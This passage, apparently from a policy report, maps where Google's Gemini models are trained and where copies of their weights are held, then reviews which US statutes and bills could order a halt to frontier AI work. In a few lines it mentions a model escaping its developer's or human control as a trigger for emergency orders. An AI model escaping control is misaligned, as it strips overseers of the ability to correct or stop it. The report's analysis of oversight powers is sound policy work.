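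Some researchers would refuse to move because they have families in London or other employers there want them. OpenAI plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, and Silver's company has raised $1.1 billion. An order against Google alone would help these competitors recruit its staff. If Britain instead stopped all frontier research in the country, those jobs would disappear too, and researchers who wanted to continue would have a much stronger reason to accept Google's offer to move them to California.

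## Where are the Gemini models trained, stored and served?

Google DeepMind's researchers in London and California use the same machines, most of which are probably elsewhere. Google's largest known AI campuses are in the American Midwest and South. Google has not said which of them trained Gemini, so any account of where the training happened relies partly on satellite photographs, building permits and guesswork. Google runs finished models in more places than it trains them, and each of those places holds a copy of the model's weights.

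### How one training run covers several buildings

Factories in Taiwan make most of Google's TPUs. Google installs the chips in blocks of 64, called cubes. A cube fits in one rack with the 16 ordinary computers that manage its chips (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Electrical cables connect the chips within a cube, and optical fibres connect the cube to a set of switches. Tiny mirrors in the switches steer light from one fibre to another, so Google can join any cubes in the system into one machine without moving a cable. DCD found that rearranging the connections took about ten seconds for the first Gemini Ultra.

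The largest machine Google can build this way is a pod. A pod has 4,096 chips in the fourth TPU generation, 8,960 in v5p and 9,216 in Ironwood, the seventh generation, which dates from 2025. An Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 32 cubes each and keep 16 cubes in reserve to replace any that fail. One large TPU cluster draws nearly 10 megawatts, according to Google figures that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, so a big campus can power many.

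Within a pod, Google uses model parallelism, in which each chip holds part of the model and passes intermediate results to the others. Across pods it uses data parallelism, in which each pod has a complete copy of the model and trains on a different share of the data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how data parallelism works between data centres. Each site uses its own data to calculate a gradient, which is a set of changes to the model's weights. The sites then exchange and combine these gradients and make the same update to every copy.

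Each data centre in such a run therefore has all the weights learned so far. If a government closed one of three sites, the run would stop at first, because pods that work in step have to wait for one another. But the other two sites would have everything they needed to continue at a lower speed. Google has plenty of practice recovering from smaller failures. Jouppi and colleagues put Gemini 2.5's "goodput", the share of normal training speed that a run achieves after time lost to faults, at 93%.

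Pods that exchange updates at every step need very fast connections, which favours data centres that are close together. Google DeepMind is trying to relax this requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a method for training one model across distant data centres with much less traffic between them. Separate groups of chips work at their own pace, so a failure in one does not hold up the rest. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for the conventional method. Google tested it by training models with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

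Frontier models are probably far larger than that, and there is no public evidence that Google has trained a Gemini model this way. If the method works at full scale, Google could divide a training run among sites in several countries, and closing one site would do less damage.

### What Google has disclosed about each generation

| Models | Chips used for training | Training sites |
|---|---|---|
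| Gemini 1.0, 2023 | TPU v4 and v5e; mainly v4 for Ultra | Several data centres for Ultra, number withheld |
| Gemini 1.5, 2024 | Several v4 pods | Several data centres, number withheld |
| Gemini 2.0, 2024 | Trillium, the sixth generation | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several v5p pods | Several data centres, number withheld |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | TPUs, generation withheld | Not disclosed |
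| Gemini 4, 2026 | TPUs, generation unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 gave the type of chip and the size of the pods, but not the number of pods or their locations. Its more recent descriptions give less detail. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions TPUs and pods, but not the chip generation, quantity or location. The July card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, names only TPUs (Google DeepMind, 2026).

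Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* states that the company trains its models on the newest generations of the chip. Gemini 3 was therefore likely trained on Ironwood or Trillium, though the statement is a general one in a promotional post. The evidence for Gemini 4 is similar. Google's infrastructure chief, Vahdat (2026), wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs are used for "training and serving our own Gemini models", but did not say which TPU generation any of them used.

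Google has good reasons for this silence. Competitors could estimate the cost of a model from the number of pods, and naming a building might attract spies or saboteurs. But without that information, a government could not tell from published documents which building to enter. It would have to make Google disclose the location or find out from staff.

In April 2026, Google claimed that its newest network can connect 134,000 of its eighth-generation training chips, TPU 8t, in a single data centre and more than a million across several sites (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*). A million chips would need at least eight data centres of that maximum size. The post, which was meant to attract cloud customers, describes a capability and does not report that any Gemini run used a million chips. It also describes turning "globally distributed infrastructure" into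 one supercomputer, but gives no example of a run that crossed a national border.

### The large American campuses

The best public map of large AI sites is *Data Centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It covers 99 sites around the world, most of them American. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling equipment in satellite images, work out how much power it could support, and combine this with permits and information about which chips were available when. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would have the same peak speed. One Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

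Google has two important groups of campuses in the Midwest. One is around Omaha, on both sides of the Missouri River, and includes the sites in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Council Bluffs (East)*. The other is around Columbus, Ohio, and includes the sites in *Google Columbus*, *Google New Albany* and *Google Lancaster*. The largest site in the table below, described in *Google Pryor (North)*, is in Oklahoma. The remaining two are in Virginia (*Google Bristow*) and Texas (*Google Red Oak*). "IT power" in the table is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

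| Campus | H100-equivalents | IT power | Does Google DeepMind use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | 637,000 | 368 MW | Speculative |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 339,000 | 237 MW | Speculative |
| Columbus, Ohio | 332,000 | 303 MW | Speculative |
| New Albany, Ohio | 324,000 | 333 MW | Speculative |
| Bristow, Virginia | 210,000 | 238 MW | Yes |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 199,000 | 237 MW | Speculative |
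| Lancaster, Ohio | 130,000 | 137 MW | No user listed |
| Red Oak, Texas | 108,000 | 77 MW | No user listed |
| Papillion, Nebraska | 101,000 | 237 MW | Speculative |

These estimates date from August to October 2026, and some are probably already too low. The New Albany total, for example, covers only the first four buildings. A fifth looked complete in May except for light work around it, and Epoch AI expected it to open about three months later.

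The table's last column is the least certain. "Speculative" is Epoch AI's own word, and even at Bristow its listing does not separate training from serving or research. Epoch AI believes that seven of the nine campuses, all except Lancaster and Red Oak, have v5p chips, the type Google used to train Gemini 2.5. Those seven are reasonable candidates for the 2.5 training run, but this depends on Epoch AI's estimates of the chip types, which it based partly on what was available when each building opened.

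The evidence for Oklahoma is firmer, although it concerns an older model. Google reported in a 2022 paper that it had trained PaLM, then a leading model, at its Oklahoma data centre. That makes Oklahoma a good guess for some of the Gemini runs.

Other American sites are harder to assess. Google has operated data centres at The Dalles in Oregon since 2006, and it has big campuses in South Carolina, Georgia, Nevada and several other states. A large data centre may contain mostly ordinary servers for search, email or video, so its size is a poor guide to how many TPUs it has, and there is no reliable public count for The Dalles. Google also rents computing from other companies, so closing every building it owns would still leave it some capacity. SpaceX is one of these companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

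Most of the known expansion is also in the United States. Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* projects 816,000 H100-equivalents at a new site in Iowa by the middle of 2027, and Omaha could reach 904,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 for research, training and serving combined, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, so Cedar Rapids alone could supply about half of the central estimate. *Google Reveals It Is Behind 506-Acre Project Clydesdale Data Center In Oklahoma* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that Google confirmed in August 2026 that it was behind a 506-acre campus planned near Tulsa.

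### Sites outside the United States

Google owns one data centre in Britain, at Waltham Cross, just north of London. It opened in September 2025 as part of a two-year, £5 billion British investment that also covered research and engineering. Google said the site would help it meet demand for AI services, including its cloud business, Search and Maps. That suggests the site is used more for serving models than for training them, but Google has not said whether it has any TPUs there. Google has also offered cloud services from the London area since 2017, so it has other computing space in Britain. The British government has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024.

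Google probably doesn't train its leading models at Waltham Cross. It had trained several generations of Gemini before the site opened, and it has far larger campuses in the United States. Epoch AI's summary of its directory of the world's largest AI data centres mentions no British site, though such a list could easily omit one of modest size. Google could still carry out a small part of a training run there, or many of the experiments that precede one, without anyone outside the company knowing.

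Elsewhere in Europe, Google has data centres in Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Germany. It also has them in Taiwan, Singapore, Japan and Chile. Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers from its Dutch region for years, so some of these sites certainly contain them. No public evidence connects any of the foreign sites to a Gemini training run. That could change with the $15 billion AI hub that Google announced in October 2025 at Visakhapatnam in India. Google expects the hub to reach gigawatt scale, about three times the IT power of New Albany today.

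### Why copies of the weights are in more places

Serving a model is easier to spread across many sites than training it. A training run needs thousands of chips working on the same calculation, while a group of chips small enough to fit in a rack can usually answer a user's request. Google has reason to spread its serving out because replies arrive sooner from a nearby machine, a fault at one site affects fewer people, and some customers want their data to stay in their own country. By 2025 Google was offering British cloud customers a version of Gemini Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models, that processed their requests only within the United Kingdom.

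That service required at least one copy of a Gemini model's weights in Britain. The same is true of every other country where Google serves Gemini. Google has not published a list of the sites that store its most capable models' weights, and it might store them at fewer sites than Flash's weights.

Extra copies need little space. Google does not disclose the size of Gemini, but a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill one terabyte. Six Ironwood chips have enough memory to hold that, although a working service would need more. Google could send the file to another continent in less than half an hour at five gigabits per second, the upper end of the range in the DiLoCo test.

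Some copies of Gemini are outside Google's own buildings. Since 2025 Google has sold Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, servers that customers can keep on their own premises, in some cases with no connection to the internet. Government agencies in Singapore were among the first customers. The Pentagon's use of Google's AI on classified networks presumably requires similar local copies. Encryption should prevent these customers from reading or copying the weights, but Google could not withdraw a model from a disconnected machine as easily as it can close the Gemini app. Gemini Nano runs on phones, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards includes Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself, but these are among the smallest Gemini models and are well behind the frontier.

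If a government seized the disks in one country, the copies in other countries would still work. The government might also be unable to read the disks, since Google encrypts stored data and could keep the keys elsewhere.

Serving sites can also do some training. In reinforcement learning during post-training, a model attempts many tasks and Google adjusts its weights according to the results. Attempting those tasks takes the same kind of computation as answering users, and Google designed TPU 8i, the companion to its new training chip, for both. If a government closed only the big training campuses, Google might still be able to improve its existing models at the sites that serve them. Google also keeps some TPU servers idle in a low-power mode, ready to start quickly when demand rises, so losing one site would not necessarily cause an immediate shortage elsewhere.

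### If one country's sites went dark

Google does not publish its AI computing by country, but a rough calculation shows how different the British and American positions are. It starts from the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total. TPUs make up almost 4 million of this. The calculation needs three more assumptions:

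- Google has AI chips in the United States, Britain and the ten other countries and territories named above, and nowhere else.
- Every foreign megawatt of IT power for AI supports 1,100 H100-equivalents, which is the average for the nine American campuses in the table.
- The power devoted to AI abroad falls somewhere between the low and high cases below. These figures are guesses. In the high case, Britain has slightly more than one average building at New Albany.

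| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power in Britain | 5 MW | 30 MW | 100 MW |
| Average AI power in each of the ten other places | 25 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW |
| Share of Google's AI computing lost if all British sites went dark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Share lost if all American sites went dark | 94% | 88% | 76% |

Epoch AI's total is uncertain, mainly because its estimate for Google's TPUs ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Using the lowest total and the high case for foreign power, the American share would fall to about 70% and the British share would rise to nearly 3%. On these estimates, Britain has roughly 0 to 3% of Google's AI computing, and the United States has roughly 70 to 95%.

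A British blackout would hardly affect the supply of computing for Gemini. Google DeepMind uses only part of Google's computing power, because Google rents much of the rest to other firms or needs it for other products, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put DeepMind's share at slightly under half, while the group's later figure of 1.58 million suggests about a third. Either way, Google could replace the lost British capacity by taking a little from its other work.

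An American blackout would be a disaster for Google, but it might not end frontier work everywhere. Google would still have between 280,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. The middle case, about 580,000, is a little over a third of what DeepMind was using at the end of 2025, and DeepMind would have to share it with cloud customers and other Google products. Even 280,000 would match the peak speed of about 13 full Ironwood pods, each roughly five times as fast as one of the v5p pods that trained Gemini 2.5. Google might be able to repeat an older training run abroad if it could clear enough machines of other work and connect them well enough. Training a successor to Gemini 4 on the same scattered machines would be much harder.

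The most important unknown is how many AI chips Google has at its foreign sites. The nine American campuses had at most 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around the time of the 5 million estimate, because the big second building at Pryor and newer ones at Omaha and Bristow opened in 2026. The location of the other 3 million or more is unknown. Much of that computing is probably at Google's other American campuses, but if Google had a million more H100-equivalents abroad than the high case assumes, the American share would be closer to half, and Google would have enough foreign computing to replace everything DeepMind was using.

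## Which US laws could be used to order a halt?

Most of what frontier AI work needs is in the United States, but no federal statute in force in December 2026 expressly lets an official order an AI developer to stop training. A president who wanted a halt would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as sanctions or military supply, or persuade Congress to pass a new one.

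President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable models, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A stricter order could not have created that authority, because a president can only direct the use of powers he already has. Officials can ask a company to hold a model back, but the company may refuse. The Center for American Progress describes one case in which a company agreed, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

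### Bills that would create the power

Several members of Congress want to give the government this authority.

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could order |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Commerce secretary | Emergency halts and a block on releasing a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, a Senate bill | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without the regulator's approval |
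| FRONTIER Act, a House bill, as of July 2026 | Commerce secretary | Suspension of development, deployment or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | Department of Homeland Security | Emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 | Federal government | A block on unsafe models |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a halt order might work. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, has since revised the bill, but Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the original procedure. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the largest Gemini models probably exceed. To order a halt, the commerce secretary would have had to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model would materially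 contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident also had to be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The company could have demanded a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. Disobedience would have carried a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Alphabet takes in more than $1 billion a day, so it could have afforded such a fine for some time, but wilful disobedience would also have been a crime. The July text made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed that clause, it would create a clear power and stop presidents from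 adapting older laws for the same purpose.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Jacobs described its halting power as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The full draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the strongest of the three main bills and the first to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into them. CAISI could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary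 would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, whereas Google went from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 in less than a year.

House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This would be useful even if no official ever orders a halt, because a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may be slow to carry one out.

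None of these bills is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September Congress had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

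### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president may then block or prohibit almost any use of, or dealing in, property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office usually writes and enforces the detailed rules.

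If the law applied to Google's chips or to Gemini's weights, it would be a very good tool for a halt, because the president could forbid Google to use them and the order could take effect as soon as he signed it. But Google is an American company that trains its models mainly in America, so both of the law's foreign conditions are hard to meet.

A president could meet the condition about the threat by pointing to foreign governments that might steal or misuse Gemini. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar reasoning under export law in June, when he told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use its models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). That reasoning supports keeping foreigners away from a model much better than it supports stopping Americans from training one. If the fear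 is that a model in Oklahoma might escape human control, the threat has a domestic source. The president could also point out that around a third of Google DeepMind's staff work in Britain, but declaring an emergency over a close ally's researchers would be diplomatically odd, even if it is legally conceivable.

The British subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is more useful for the condition about property. It is a foreign national, and American courts have read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, because the foreigners it was meant to help had a beneficial interest in the money. Government lawyers could similarly argue that DeepMind Technologies has an interest in Gemini because the company sold Google some of the research behind the model.

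How far that argument goes depends on which property the president wants to control:

| Property | Does the British company supply a foreign interest? |
|---|---|
| The £459 million that Alphabet companies owed it at the end of 2024 | Yes, because the company is the creditor |
| Future contracts for research | Yes, because the company is a party |
| Patents it still holds | Yes, for those patents |
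| Gemini's weights | Doubtful, unless its contracts gave it continuing rights |
| Google's chips in the United States | No evidence of any interest |

The president has a strong argument for controlling the money but a weak one for controlling the model weights. The accounts of DeepMind Technologies suggest that it is paid in full for its research and keeps no stake in the results, though a secret contract might show otherwise. If the company had kept a licence or a share of future income, the president's case for controlling the weights would be far stronger.

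Sanctions against DeepMind Technologies would stop Google from paying it, but the researchers work for other Alphabet companies. To cut the London researchers off from Google in California, the US Treasury would also have to sanction their employers, probably including Google UK.

Alphabet's foreign shareholders are a weaker basis for the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. American law treats a company's property as its own, not its shareholders', and if a few foreign shareholders were enough, the president could use IEEPA against almost any large listed company. Foreign customers have an interest in their own contracts with Google, so IEEPA is a somewhat better fit for an order to stop serving them.

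The Berman Amendment would be another obstacle to that kind of order. It bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress passed the exemption in 1988 with publications and films in mind, and later extended it to any format. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, finds IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law for cutting off access to a model, partly because a model and its answers are arguably informational materials.

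The Berman Amendment exempts information that crosses a border. The exemption fits Gemini's answers well, since they are mostly text and images. The weights are harder to classify, because nobody reads them and they work more like a program. A training run inside one American data centre imports and exports nothing, so the amendment would be a better defence for the Gemini app abroad than for the run. To stop the run, the government would still need a foreign interest in the chips or weights.

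### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence, and it does not require a foreign connection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* names it, along with the export regulations, among the most promising existing powers for tracking and licensing advanced AI. Tracking is easier than licensing under the Act, which lets officials demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect premises. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the power to require those reports came from the statute.

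Officials could use a demand for information to find out which buildings Google uses to train Gemini and where it keeps copies of the weights. The demand would not itself stop any work, but officials could then draft an order that named the right sites.

The Act also lets the government place priority orders, which a company must fulfil before its other work. Google already sells time on its TPUs, so the government could order so much that Gemini's training had to wait. The government would have to pay for that time. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting the estimated 1.58 million that Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $76 million a day. The government would need to rent only the share used for training, but Google could move Gemini to other chips.

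It is harder to say whether officials may use the Act to forbid production. Besides setting priorities, the president may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop making something or using a particular facility. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to hold back exports of masks and gloves, which American hospitals needed.

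So the power to direct production includes some power to forbid it. But the agency stopped those exports to keep scarce goods available for a more urgent use, and an order to leave TPUs idle would not supply anyone. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot reasonably be met otherwise. The government would have a stronger legal case for diverting the chips than for banning the work. It could, for instance, assign Google's computing to finding security flaws in power grids and hospitals, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Gemini's training would stop as a side effect, for as long as the government had a believable use for the machines.

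Wilfully disobeying a priority or allocation order carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. These penalties are weak for a company of Alphabet's size, and only the prison term is likely to deter anyone.

Most of the Act is also temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, and the main powers have since depended on further extensions. Trump was still reassigning them in March 2026, when he let the commerce and energy secretaries each use them independently (PolicyRisk's *Delegations Adjusted for Faster Defense Act Emergency Responses* (2026)). A lapse would remove the powers to set priorities, allocate resources and demand information until Congress restored them, so an official planning a halt would first have to check that they were in force.

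### Export controls

Export law is the only existing authority that US officials have used to take a leading model out of service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes rules for whole industries, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

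The June order that blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was such a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. No other agency reviewed the letter first, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

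On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He soon withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Officials had imposed a worldwide withdrawal in an evening and reversed it within weeks, which is about the speed a halt of frontier work would need.

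### How a letter could cut London off

A letter to Google could separate the London staff from Gemini without the help of any British official. Suppose Lutnick required a licence before Google released Gemini 4's weights, or the technical knowledge needed to train them, to any foreign person. The licence requirement would apply in America and in London:

| Who receives the weights or knowledge | How US law classifies it |
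|---|---|
| Staff in London, from a data centre in Iowa | An export to Britain |
| A British researcher working in Mountain View | A deemed export to Britain |
| An Italian researcher in London, from a colleague there | A deemed re-export to Italy |
| An American citizen or permanent resident in Mountain View | Not an export |

The deemed-export rule treats a release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation can count as a release, so an engineer in California who explained a controlled training method to someone in London on a video call would need a licence, just as if the engineer had sent a file.

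Google would have to cut off the London staff's access to the weights and much of the related code, and check the immigration status of everyone in America working on Gemini. The checks would be easier than sorting customers by nationality, as Anthropic would have had to do in June, because employers already keep records of their staff's right to work.

Google could not get around the letter by moving people to California. A London researcher who transferred on an L-1 visa would remain a foreign person until becoming a permanent resident, which often takes years. The letter might therefore also cover people who had moved from London in 2026, depending on their immigration status. Google could apply for licences, but an article in Lawfare on biosecurity testing found that getting permission to share certain biological information with foreign experts, including British ones, can take a month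 or more.

The weights are also the best fit for export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself" and points out that a control on weights would reach a company's foreign employees but not its ordinary users, who never receive a copy. He warns that such a control could exclude the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model. Google faces this risk because DeepMind has done much of its safety research in London.

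Such a letter would still not order anyone to stop training. American citizens and permanent residents could continue in Mountain View on the same chips. Losing the foreign staff in its American offices as well would hurt Google more than losing London alone. The company does not publish their number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining researchers could finish a frontier model.

### Where export law is weak

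The law is much less clear about people who use a model without holding its weights. BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In 2016 it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

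The government's best reply is that users can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On this reasoning, a letter that kept Gemini's weights from foreign staff would be fairly secure against a legal challenge, but a letter that copied the June terms to close the Gemini app would be open to one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter within two weeks.

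London researchers who start computing jobs on American machines but never open the weight files fall between those cases. They change the weights without necessarily seeing them. Google could argue under the 2016 rule that such work is not a release, though a company facing criminal penalties might not want to rely on that argument.

A further weakness of the provision on emerging technologies is that it requires the president to identify them through an interagency process, and to consider how far they already exist abroad and whether controls would harm American research. Kessler's statement that nobody outside Commerce had to review the letter appears inconsistent with that requirement, unless the government relied only on the military intelligence provision. Cremean (2026), in a law journal article on AI and the 2018 Act, concludes that export controls on AI would have marginal benefits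 at best under the factors officials must consider.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on the export control list. It made broad exceptions for close allies, including Britain, so it would not by itself have cut off Google's London office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It could write a new rule without Congress, and a rule for the whole industry would be easier to defend than a letter sent to one company for reasons that were not public.

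BIS has since found a way to control remote computing through the hardware. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Google DeepMind is not Chinese, so the rule does not restrict its use of Google's chips. But if Google tried to get around a halt by replacing its American computing with new sites overseas, BIS could use the same method and require a licence before more TPUs went there.

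### The wartime communications power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 contains a power sometimes called the president's internet kill switch. Once the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, he may close any facility for wire communication, or let a government department take it over, with compensation for the owner. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A separate part of the section requires only a national emergency, but it covers radio stations and is of little use against a data centre.

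"Wire communication" includes signals sent through cables and the related equipment and services, so it almost certainly covers the lines that connect a Google data centre to the rest of the world. If the president closed those lines, the site could not respond to users, exchange updates with other data centres or receive instructions from London. A training run spread across several sites would stop, at least until Google rearranged it.

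A training run inside one building might continue. Optical fibres connect the chips there too, so a determined lawyer could argue that the whole pod is a communications facility, but its purpose is computation. Closing an entire campus would also cut off Google's other services there, possibly including email and search for millions of people. The section is best suited to a war in which the president already wants control of the networks, and it could not sensibly be used in a peacetime dispute over AI safety.

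### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy AI models. Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, misled customers about how it used their pictures, and its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the facial recognition models it had built with those pictures. That remedy goes further than a pause because it destroys the model's weights. But the FTC would need evidence that Google had deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, and a contested case can take years.

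### State law

California, Alphabet's home state, has the best-known state law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not include a power to stop a training run.

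SB 53 gives some legal force to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. If Google released a model without an approval that the framework required, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking a published promise. But Google can follow the framework and keep training. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

California came closer to having the power to order a halt in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. With a stronger law, California could punish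 Google, which has its headquarters there, but it could not shut the company's largest known campuses, which are in other states.

Congress could pre-empt (override) these laws with a federal one, but it has not done so. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lawsuits are slower and less certain than a statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September draft would have replaced state laws in return for federal power to block unsafe models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. By December the three main bills all left room for stronger state laws. If one of them passed in that form, states could still pass laws that let them order a halt.

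### Which law reaches which part

The table covers laws already on the books. "Doubtful" means that an official could make the argument but the law's wording fits badly.

| Law | Training runs in the United States | Gemini's weights | London staff | Service to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Doubtful without a foreign interest in the chips | Doubtful, unless the British company has rights in them | Yes, if the order names their employers | Foreign users only, subject to the exemption for information |
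| DPA, while its main powers are in force | Possible, by diverting chips to defence work | Can reveal where copies are | No direct reach | Possible, by diverting chips |
| Export controls | Only by excluding foreign staff | Can keep them from foreigners, but not from Americans | Yes, by closing access to weights and know-how | Disputed, and foreign users only |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Only runs that depend on outside connections | No | Can cut their links to American sites | Yes, in a war or threat of war |
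| FTC powers | Slow, and only after unlawful conduct | Can lead to deletion | No direct reach | Slow, and only after unlawful conduct |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Fines only, if Google breaks its own framework |

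## Would a US halt order hold up in court, and could pressure replace it?

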